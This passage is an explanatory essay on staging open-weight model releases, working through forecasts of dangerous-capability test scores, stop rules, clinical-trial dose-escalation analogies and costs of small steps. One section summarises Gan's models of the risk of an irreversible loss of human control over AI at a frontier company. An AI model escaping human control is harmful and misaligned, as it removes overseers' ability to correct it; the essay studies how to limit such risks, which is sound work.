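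The developer first fits a straight line to the scores against compute, counted in doublings. The line rises by 3.3 points per doubling, and the scores typically lie about 2 points from it. For each possible step, the developer then takes the line's central forecast and adds a margin from the formula for prediction intervals. The margin is one-sided because the developer only needs to guard against a score that is too high. With four models, this makes *t* 2.92. For a fourfold step, the central forecast is 46.5 and the standard error is 3.2, so the upper prediction is 46.5 + 2.92 × 3.2, or 55.8. If the trend holds, the new model has a 5% chance of scoring higher than that.

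| Step beyond the last model | Central forecast | 95% upper prediction | Chance of scoring above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 43.2 | 51.7 | 1.4% |
| 4 times | 46.5 | 55.8 | 2.6% |
| 8 times | 49.8 | 60.1 | 5.1% |
| 16 times | 53.1 | 64.5 | 11% |
| 64 times | 59.7 | 73.3 | 48% |

To find the largest step, the developer sets the upper prediction equal to 60 and solves for compute, which gives a step of about 7.8 times. The largest step in whole doublings is therefore fourfold, because an eightfold step would put the upper prediction a tenth of a point above 60. *Single-Use Calibration Intervals*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the same calculation for measuring instruments and recommends solving the equation numerically. The result is approximate even under good conditions. In NIST's simulations of a temperature sensor, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of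 the time did so about 93.5% of the time. Rounding down to a whole doubling is a sensible way to allow for that kind of error.

A developer that used only the central forecast would take a much larger step. That forecast reaches the limit of 60 at 6.1 doublings, a 68-fold increase in compute. A model built with that much compute would have an even chance of scoring above the limit and about an 8% chance of scoring above the threshold of 70.

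The developer might not have seen a problem from the size of the step alone. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of one 12-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, and found them useful if they were based on models within a factor of about 100 of its compute. A 68-fold step is inside that range. But the researchers could fit their curve to checkpoints saved during training, while the invented developer has four data points.

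The developer could also easily use a *confidence interval* by mistake. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains that a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the line. Its upper value for an eightfold step would be 58.3, and the developer would wrongly approve that step.

### Choosing the tolerated risk

The 5% tolerance is a choice, and the largest step depends heavily on it. If the developer tolerated a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, it could increase its compute eightfold. At 2.5% it could only double its compute, and at 1% even doubling would be too much.

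Some cancer trials make the same choice openly when they look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. One method, *escalation with overdose control*, gives the next patient the dose whose estimated chance of exceeding that maximum equals a figure set in advance. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) reviews the method. A developer could likewise publish the chance it will accept of taking too large a step.

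In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) study a general version of the problem, in which the goal is to raise a setting, such as a drug dose, as high as possible without its effect passing a limit. Their algorithm repeatedly tries the setting at which the upper estimate of the effect equals the limit. They prove that it will very probably choose only safe settings if the effect never falls as the setting rises, the lowest setting is safe, and the effect is smooth to a known degree.

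The first assumption is reasonable for well-developed models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that the best scores after post-training rose consistently with compute, while base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. The developer should therefore fit its line to fully post-trained and carefully elicited models. Known smoothness is much harder to defend as an assumption. Losalka and Scarlett's algorithm can also take many measurements near the limit, while a developer gets one new model at each stage.

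### The slope rule

A simpler rule needs no fitted line. The developer takes the room left below its limit and divides it by the steepest rise it thinks possible:

largest step in doublings = (limit − latest score) / steepest slope.

In the example, the room is 60 − 41, or 19 points. If each doubling of compute raises the score by at most 5 points, the developer can take 3.8 doublings, which is about 14 times the compute. Rounded down to three whole doublings, the step is eightfold, twice what the interval rule allows.

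Control engineers use this rule to explore settings for robots and other machines without damaging them. They call the steepest slope a *Lipschitz constant*. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes knowing this constant as a very common assumption in the field. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts from settings known to be safe and moves outwards only as far as the steepest slope permits. For a quantity that must stay below a limit, *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) requires that the upper estimate at a tested point, plus the steepest slope times the distance to the new point, not exceed that limit.

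The upper estimate matters because the latest score may be too low. If the true score of the invented developer's last model could be 44 instead of 41, the room shrinks to 16 points and the largest step falls from 14 times to about 9 times.

The two rules give different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about the slope. The interval rule assumes that the straight line will continue, but adds a wide margin because the slope is estimated from only four models. The slope rule allows the curve to bend in any way, as long as it never rises faster than 5 points per doubling. It would match the interval rule's exact answer of 7.8 times if the developer assumed a steepest slope of 6.4 points per doubling.

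The figure of 5 has a weak basis because it is only the steepest slope the developer has seen so far, the rise per doubling between the third and fourth models. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that estimating the bound from data does not work when every trial has to be safe, because the trials that supply the data must already be safe. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, lists how to estimate the slope and the safety threshold when neither is known beforehand as open questions.

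A correct slope limit is not enough either. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on an artificial test function with a valid slope limit, 10% above the steepest slope they had measured. To estimate the error in SafeOpt's predictions, they used a common rule of thumb instead of a proven bound. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. But proven bounds can be so conservative that they prevent any exploration, just as a 1% tolerance prevents the invented developer from taking any step.

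The slope rule is most useful when the bound has support from outside the developer's own series, such as the steepest gain any comparable model has made on the same test. A developer that can use both rules should take the smaller of the two steps they allow.

### What the next score changes

Suppose the invented developer trains a model with four times the compute, and it scores 52, below both the limit of 60 and the upper prediction of 55.8. If the line was right, there was about an 11% chance of a score at least this high, so the result does not refute the forecast.

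Even so, the score leaves little room for another step. It is 5.5 points above the central forecast and has used up 11 of the 19 points of room. Refitting the line to all five models raises the slope to 3.85 points per doubling and the typical scatter to 2.6 points. For another doubling, the central forecast is now 53.7 and the upper prediction is 61.9, which is over the limit. The largest step is now a factor of about 1.5, so the developer cannot take another doubling.

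The developer could have worked out the consequences of each possible score before running the test:

| Score of the new model | Upper prediction for another 2 times | Upper prediction for another 4 times | Next step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 4 times |
| 46.5 (as forecast) | 55.1 | 58.7 | 4 times |
| 49 | 57.6 | 61.5 | 2 times |
| 52 | 61.9 | 66.4 | none |

Publishing such a table in advance would let outsiders check the decision as soon as they knew the score. The table also shows that a low score does little to increase the developer's next step. A score of 43 lowers the slope, but it also adds to the scatter because it is further from the old line, so the next step stays at fourfold.

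The rise from 41 to 52 also breaks the slope rule's assumption, because it is 5.5 points per doubling and the assumed maximum was 5. If the developer had taken the 14-fold step that the slope rule allowed, a rise at that rate would have brought the score to about 62. The developer now has to raise its slope bound, but raising it only to 5.5 would repeat the mistake.

A line fitted to only the first three models would have predicted 37.3 for the fourth, which scored 41. The forecasts for the last two models were therefore too low by 3.7 and 5.5 points. Two misses in the same direction are weak evidence, but they are what a developer would see if the curve were bending upwards. In that case, even the refitted line would underestimate the next model's score.

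A steeper slope also weakens the buffer. At 3.3 points per doubling, the 10-point buffer covered roughly an eightfold gain in effective compute from later improvements. At 3.85, it covers only about a sixfold gain. To keep covering an eightfold gain, the developer would need a buffer of about 11.6 points, which would put the limit at 58.4.

More evidence might later justify another doubling. The developer could train four models at the sizes between its releases and test them without publishing them. If the slope and scatter stayed the same, the upper prediction for another doubling would fall from 61.9 to 59.7, which is just under the original limit of 60 but still above the revised limit of 58.4.

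### From calculation to procedure

Drug regulators require similar planning in early trials. The European Medicines Agency, EMA, tells companies to state the largest fold increase from one group of participants to the next, the maximum number of groups and the highest exposure before a trial begins. They must also describe how new data will change the planned doses. If they depart from these rules, they have to submit a formal amendment. A developer of open weights could follow a similar procedure:

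1. Before training, write down the test, threshold, buffer, tolerated chance of exceeding the limit and largest step allowed whatever the formula gives. Record the forecast for the new model and give an outsider a dated copy.
2. Test the exact version intended for release, with the same effort at elicitation as for the earlier models.
3. Score the forecast by recording its error and whether the result exceeded the upper prediction.
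4. Refit the line, revise the slope bound and buffer, and calculate the next step by both rules.
5. Decide whether to continue, shrink the step, hold or stop.

The fixed maximum in the first item limits the step if the formula gives a far too large answer. *Joint TITE-CRM*, a trial design for treatments whose harms may appear late, uses a statistical model to choose doses but never lets the next dose exceed twice the highest dose tried so far.

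Registering a forecast has precedents. After its predictions for GPT-4, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* scores predictions with *pinball loss*, which here penalises underestimating a model, the more dangerous error, more heavily than overestimating it. For a 95% upper prediction, the loss is 0.95 for each point the model scores above the prediction and 0.05 for each point below. The invented model scored 3.8 points below its upper prediction, for a loss of 0.19. Had it scored 3.8 points above, the loss would have been 3.6.

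Researchers can also check *coverage*, the share of later models that stay below the predicted limit. A developer with few releases learns very little from this. Even if each release had only an 80% chance of staying below its limit, five independent releases would all do so about a third of the time. The developer should therefore make forecasts for several dangerous tasks and for checkpoints during training, though the errors in these forecasts will be correlated.

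The final decision follows from rules that the developer sets in advance:

- Continue if the score is within the upper prediction and the recalculated step is no smaller than the last one. The fixed maximum still applies.
- Shrink the step if the recalculated one is smaller but still at least a doubling.
- Hold if no doubling fits, if the score exceeds the upper prediction or if evidence from the last release is incomplete.
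- Stop if the new model scores above the limit, if a public model turns out to be more dangerous than the threshold allows, or if the last release has led to serious harm that defences cannot contain.

The invented developer is in the third position. It may publish the model that scored 52 if the rest of its evidence is satisfactory, but it should not plan a stronger one until it has learned more. If a model scores above its upper prediction, the developer should find out why before publishing it. Stopping means publishing neither the new model nor any stronger one until there is new evidence about the danger or the defences.

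A stop rule works best when it leaves little to interpret. *Joint TITE-CRM* excludes a dose, and every higher dose, once there is more than a 95% probability that over 30% of patients would have serious side effects in the first treatment cycle. Anyone can check this by counting the patients who had such side effects, since the limit is reached at three out of three, four out of six or five out of nine. If the rule excludes the lowest dose, the whole trial stops.

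### Evidence to collect before the next release

The calculation deals only with capability. The EMA guideline also makes the size of a dose increase depend on how reliably doctors can spot harm before it becomes serious or irreversible. Developers of open weights have little ability to spot harm early and none to recall a model, so by this standard they should take smaller steps than their test scores alone would allow. They should also have the following evidence from the last release:

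- a record of incidents over a period long enough to include slow-developing misuse;
- an estimate of the share of incidents that monitoring detects;
- a retest of the last model with the fine-tuning methods and tools that have appeared since its release;
- confirmation that defenders have updated their detectors and fixed the weaknesses that the last model revealed;
- the results of outside tests on the new model, and a comparison with other open models now available.

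The test score affects how long the developer must go without detecting an incident before it releases the next model. Suppose the hypothetical developer tolerates four incidents a month, detects half of them and expects the next model to double their rate. By the zero-incident bound, it needs three months without a detected incident. If it concludes from the unexpectedly high score that the next model could triple the rate, it needs four and a half months.

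A retest can shorten the schedule too. If new methods have raised the score of the model released a year ago from 41 to 47, users are gaining 6 points a year, and a 10-point buffer will last about 20 months. The developer then has to consider whether people will still be using its next model after those 20 months.

Developers will often face commercial pressure to release before all this is ready. Under EMA's guideline, safety should not be compromised to get data faster or for logistical reasons. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*, a summary of the guidance, also describes a rolling review of new data and criteria for stopping a study. A developer can review evidence as it arrives, but should not treat missing evidence as favourable.

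### How the calculation can fail

With too few models, the answer may depend on one of them. If the invented developer left out its oldest model before the first calculation, the upper prediction for a doubling would rise from 51.7 to 71.4, and the developer could take no step at all. It can check for this problem by repeating the calculation without each model in turn. To reduce the problem, it could also test other developers' models. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models from several families gave nearly the same forecasts of the effects of post-training as their full set of 47. But the developer would have to run its own dangerous-capability test on all of the models it added.

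A test can also stop distinguishing between models. When scores bunch near the maximum, the line flattens and the formula allows larger steps just as the test becomes uninformative. One warning sign is that a new model barely improves on the usual test but improves greatly on a harder one. The problem is worse at the bottom of the scale. If four models all score zero, the line is flat and has no scatter, so the formula predicts zero for every future model and allows a step of any size. The developer then needs partial-credit scores or many more attempts per task before it can use the calculation.

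Guesswork in setting the threshold directly affects the size of the step. If the invented developer had set the threshold at 65 instead of 70, the first calculation would have allowed only a doubling, and at 75 it would have allowed a 16-fold step. If a developer cannot explain what a model scoring 70 could do that a model scoring 65 could not, it should repeat the calculation for every threshold it considers plausible and use the smallest step. In a related request, Stelling and colleagues ask one company whose framework mentions a safety buffer for more detail on any forecasting exercises behind the buffer.

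A new training method can shift the whole line upwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tested this by fitting limits to one period's open-weight models and checking them against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. On difficult maths problems, too many newer models exceeded the limit at first, and the researchers expect a new kind of training to have the same effect. They compared models only within the range of compute they had already seen, so even the good results do not show that the limits would hold for larger models.

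Before training its next model, the hypothetical developer could check for such a shift by applying the new method to its previous model. If the score rose by 6 points, the developer could add 6 to each upper prediction in the first table. A fourfold step would then reach 61.8 and fail, while a doubling would reach 57.7 and pass. This correction is a minimum, because a larger model might gain more than 6 points from the same method.

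A developer may change the forecast or the rules after seeing the result. When the new model scores 52, another doubling has about an 8% chance of exceeding the limit, but the developer could permit it by raising its tolerance from 5% to 10%. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials* (Wheeler, 2016) describes a similar fault in cancer trials. A trial should not raise the dose immediately after a patient has a toxic reaction, but some methods that relax the tolerated risk over time, whatever happens to patients, can recommend doing so. In a weight release, signs of the same fault include dropping an old score as unreliable, adopting a new formula or raising a threshold after the test. The developer may have a good reason for such a change, but it should apply the change only from the next forecast onwards and also publish the answer under the old rules.

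## What many small steps cost and when they help

The calculation gives the largest step a developer can justify, but the developer can take smaller ones. Suppose it wants to raise the effective compute of its public models 64-fold and watches for three months before each release. With 2x steps, this takes six stages and 18 months; with 4x steps, three stages and nine months; and with 8x steps, two stages and six months. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, over a much narrower range.

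If the industry's effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, it takes about 15 to 18 months to grow 64-fold. A developer that doubles the effective compute of its releases every three months therefore moves at roughly the industry's speed. So does one that takes a 4x step every six months, because the speed of a schedule depends on the length of the wait as much as on the size of the step.

### How soon rivals catch up

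In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The May figure may be too low, because the average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes about seven months to rise that far.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the top open model for cyber tasks, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. The lag varies by model too. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind in early December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

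Suppose the last model in the 64-fold range would match today's best closed model. If the four-month lag holds, someone else will publish an equally capable open model before even the two-stage schedule ends. At the industry's pace, a 64-fold range covers about 17 to 22 index points. The best open model is 8 points below the best closed model, so more than half the range lies below a model that anyone can already download.

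The developer could start near that model's level and stage only the last 8 points, which amount to two to three doublings. It would still need a fixed reference point and domain tests, because more of the range may be new in cybersecurity.

Rivals also release often. Between early November 2025 and late April 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai released six open-weight models that appear in Epoch AI's published scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January, and its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 just under three months later, a gain of about one doubling. A developer that had matched Kimi K2.5 in January and waited three months to publish a model one doubling ahead would have found an equivalent already public.

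A rival's release lowers the marginal risk of the next stage. But, as with CTRL and GPT-2, it also makes three months with little observed misuse harder to interpret, because people who would have misused the developer's model may have switched to the rival's. PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same week that Mistral published those of Large 4. Anyone investigating a later rise in misuse would struggle to separate the effects of the two. But a developer can also study what people do with a rival's model, and may learn as much from that as from a stage of its own.

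Rivals can take longer to catch up during a pause than their lag suggests. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and the follower has less to learn from them as the gap closes. A single developer of open weights cannot count on this effect, because its rivals can also learn from closed models that keep improving while it pauses.

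### What each stage costs

Every stage needs worst-case fine-tuning, outside tests and a retest of earlier models, and this work costs about the same whether the step is large or small. Smaller steps also need larger tests to measure. Suppose a model's success rate is near 50% and rises by 3.3 percentage points per doubling. To shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of the expected gain, the developer needs about 1,760 tasks for a 2x step, 440 for a 4x step and 200 for an 8x step.

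Halving the number of doublings in each step quadruples the number of tasks needed per stage and doubles the number of stages. Over the whole range, the developer makes about 10,600 attempts with 2x steps and 1,300 with 4x steps. At $10 an attempt, the average in AISI's larger cyber tests, the 2x steps cost about $106,000 and the 4x steps about $13,000. That is a small expense for a company that trains large models, but hard tasks are scarce, as AISI found in its cyber tests. Running both models on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, though a smaller step would still need more tasks than a larger one.

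The delay also hurts users. If the developer has already trained the final model, users wait a year longer for it under the 2x schedule than under the 8x schedule. A rival's equally capable model limits that loss, but it also removes much of the reason for the delay.

A developer under pressure may keep its steps small but shorten the waits between them. Six steps in nine months leave six weeks for each. That doubles the zero-incident bound, and misuse that takes two months to prepare will not appear before the next release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that because so little is tracked in advance, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused.

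### When splitting a step reduces risk

Whether smaller steps are worthwhile depends on how risk grows with step size. Let *D* be the total distance in doublings and *N* the number of equal steps, so each step covers *D*/*N* doublings.

If the risk of a step is proportional to its size, with a constant *k*, the total is

*N* × *k*(*D*/*N*) = *kD*.

Splitting a release into more steps does not by itself change the total risk. If each release also carries some fixed risk, such as a mistake in preparing it, splitting increases the total.

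If risk rises with the square of the size, the total is

*N* × *k*(*D*/*N*)² = *kD*²/*N*.

If risk grows with the square of step size, three equal steps carry a third of the risk of one large step. Risk could grow this way if defenders can cope with small changes but not large ones. The GPT-2 detectors provide a rare measurement. The error rate of the detector trained on the smallest model was 2.7, 8.4 and 20 percentage points higher on output from models that were 1.5, 2.6 and 3.7 doublings larger. Dividing each increase by the square of the number of doublings gives 1.2, 1.2 and 1.5, so the extra errors grew at least as fast as the square.

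Splitting the release helps in that case only if website operators retrain their detectors at each stage. An operator who never retrained would end up with the same 20 points of extra errors whether the release took one step or six. The quadratic rule assumes that something resets between releases, and a developer should be able to say what.

Now suppose each stage costs *c*, in the same units as risk. The developer wants to minimise

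*kD*²/*N* + *cN*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives −*kD*²/*N*² + *c* = 0, so the best number of steps is

*N* = *D*√(*k*/*c*).

With *D* = 6, *k* = 1 and *c* = 4, this gives 6 × √(1/4), or three steps of 4x.

| Steps | Size of each | Total risk | Cost of stages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64x | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 8x | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| 3 | 4x | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | 2x | 6 | 24 | 30 |

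The sum changes little near its minimum, so it is only 8% higher with two steps than with three. The best step size is √(*c*/*k*) doublings, which does not depend on the total distance. At that size, the risk of one step equals the cost of one stage.

Setting *c* at 4 already assumes that the burden of a stage equals the risk of a 4x step, so the example does not prove that 4x is the right step. If the burden were a quarter as large, the best step would be 2x, and if it were four times as large, 16x. Nobody has measured either constant for a weight release. The formula is mainly useful for showing what would justify changing the step size. Cheaper tests would justify smaller steps. Larger steps make more sense when rivals are about to publish equally capable models, since waiting then achieves less.

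### State hazard and step hazard

The formula applies a fixed penalty to each stage and leaves out what happens while the developer waits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes time in its model of a frontier AI company. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

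Gan separates two sources of danger. *State hazard* is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in use. *Step hazard* is the risk per unit of capability gained, because each stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows. The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is state hazard, *k* is step hazard, *v* is how fast capability rises, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each month of safety research adds to *S*, which reduces both hazards for all later models.

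Without safety research, going slower increases the total risk. The company spends more months at each level, which adds state hazard, while total step hazard stays the same because the company still has to cross the same range. In one of Gan's examples, limits on research compute extend the 18 months to 30, which raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing during that time.

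If safety research works, the gains can be large. Under Gan's main policy, the company devotes all its compute to safety for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can develop at the original pace with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if research is only 0.69 times as productive as Gan's central assumption. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including all of the value from the first two years. In this scenario, 12 months is the longest the company can delay before a rival catches up. If productivity could be below 0.57 times the central assumption, no policy can guarantee that the company meets this deadline and stays within Gan's monthly limit on risk.

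These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the 12-month deadline from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that state and step hazard were equal at full speed, and that step hazard per month is proportional to speed, which corresponds to the case above where splitting changes nothing. If step hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, rushing to catch up after a pause could add risk.

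Gan models loss of control at a frontier developer, so only the structure of the argument applies to misuse of open weights, not the percentages. State hazard would become the misuse that a public model enables each month, step hazard would become the new misuse that each release makes possible, and safety knowledge would become the strength of society's defences. A companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives this comparison some support by counting misuse of a deployed model as part of state risk.

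Gan counts risk only until the final model arrives, so a slower path means more months of exposure. With published weights, however, the risk continues after the final release. Over a fixed period of, say, three years, delaying a stronger model reduces the time people have to misuse it, even if defences do not improve. It also reduces the time for beneficial use by the same amount.

Gan also finds that waiting helps most near the start of the scenario. By month 16 of the 18, an extra month at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to protect. A developer releasing weights has a similar reason to wait longest before it publishes any model close to dangerous, since a pause after that protects people only from the next model.

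### Learning between stages

Stages can also help by giving the developer a chance to stop. Suppose danger begins at an unknown point in the 64-fold range, equally likely to be anywhere on a log scale, and tests before release would miss it. The developer stops if it notices harm after a release, and it has a 50% chance of noticing in any three months. The table shows how far past the dangerous point the public models end up on average.

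| Steps | Wait for each | Total time | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 64x | 3 months | 3 months | 3.0 doublings |
| Two of 8x | 3 months | 6 months | 2.3 doublings |
| Three of 4x | 3 months | 9 months | 1.8 doublings |
| Six of 2x | 6 weeks | 9 months | 1.7 doublings |
| Three of 4x | 6 months | 18 months | 1.4 doublings |
| Six of 2x | 3 months | 18 months | 1.2 doublings |

Taking six steps in the nine months that three would have taken barely reduces the overshoot. Keeping three steps and doubling the wait between them helps much more. If the developer never notices harm, the overshoot is three doublings on every schedule. Either change helps only with dangers that tests before release would miss, since a developer that finds a danger in testing can stop without any overshoot.

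*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses this combination of size and time more generally. In its model, a company scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad and cannot scale it back down. This irreversibility fits published weights well. People learn about the technology *by doing*, as it scales up, which risks going too far, and *by waiting*, as time passes, which delays the benefits.

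Some harms become visible only when a model is capable enough and enough time has passed. A developer will miss them by monitoring a weak model for a long time or a strong one only briefly. The developer may therefore have to wait longer after releasing a stronger model, even if the previous stage was uneventful.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the company may go by each date. The regulator sets each cap using what it has learned so far, and the company may go slower without penalty. They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result for society, whatever the company knows privately and even if the company bears less of the harm or takes more of the gains than society does. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels.

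The guarantee works because a company that chooses to go slower than the limit keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives. In the model, this never leaves society worse off than going as fast as the rule allows. A regulator can therefore leave slower companies alone and concentrate on preventing companies from going too fast.

For staged weight releases, such a limit would cap the effective compute or dangerous capability of the developer's public models by a given date. A promise of "4x every three months" would not qualify unless the cap responded to evidence. The theory gives no figure for the cap, and it covers only one company under one regulator. A cap on one developer would do little to limit rivals who are free to publish their own weights.

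### Time for defenders and routine approvals

The best argument for small steps is that defenders can use the time between them. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a technology that can become safe as people develop remedies, and assume that making it safe gets no easier as it scales up. Under these assumptions, waiting has value even if nobody learns anything new about the danger. Thinking Machines similarly argues that a model too risky to publish today may become acceptable as defences improve.

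But delay also keeps useful models from defenders. OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models into gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts content according to a written safety policy. Thinking Machines cites this as a defence built by fine-tuning and wants defenders everywhere to be able to build their own. Hugging Face also relied on open weights when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Early access for vetted organisations solves part of the problem, but it may not reach a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software.

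Whether many small steps are worthwhile depends on what defenders would do with the extra months. If they are patching flaws that the last model exposed, waiting can prevent attacks. If they already have equally capable models and have finished patching, another three months adds little protection. Small steps also do little for defenders if each one makes them start again, for example by retraining a detector that takes four months to build.

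After five uneventful releases, reviewers may treat the sixth as a formality, even though it brings the public models closest to the threshold. The risk of exceeding the limit also accumulates across releases. If each has an independent 5% chance of exceeding it, the chance that at least one does is 14% over three steps and 26% over six. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can accept only about 1.7% per step over three steps, or 0.9% over six. In the worked example, a 1% tolerance already ruled out a doubling.

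A wait may have little to do with safety. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that the research firm RedMonk found the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights was generally getting longer, and the reasons were shifting from safety review to business. Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's. Outsiders cannot tell a safety stage from a commercial delay unless the developer has published its stop rules in advance.
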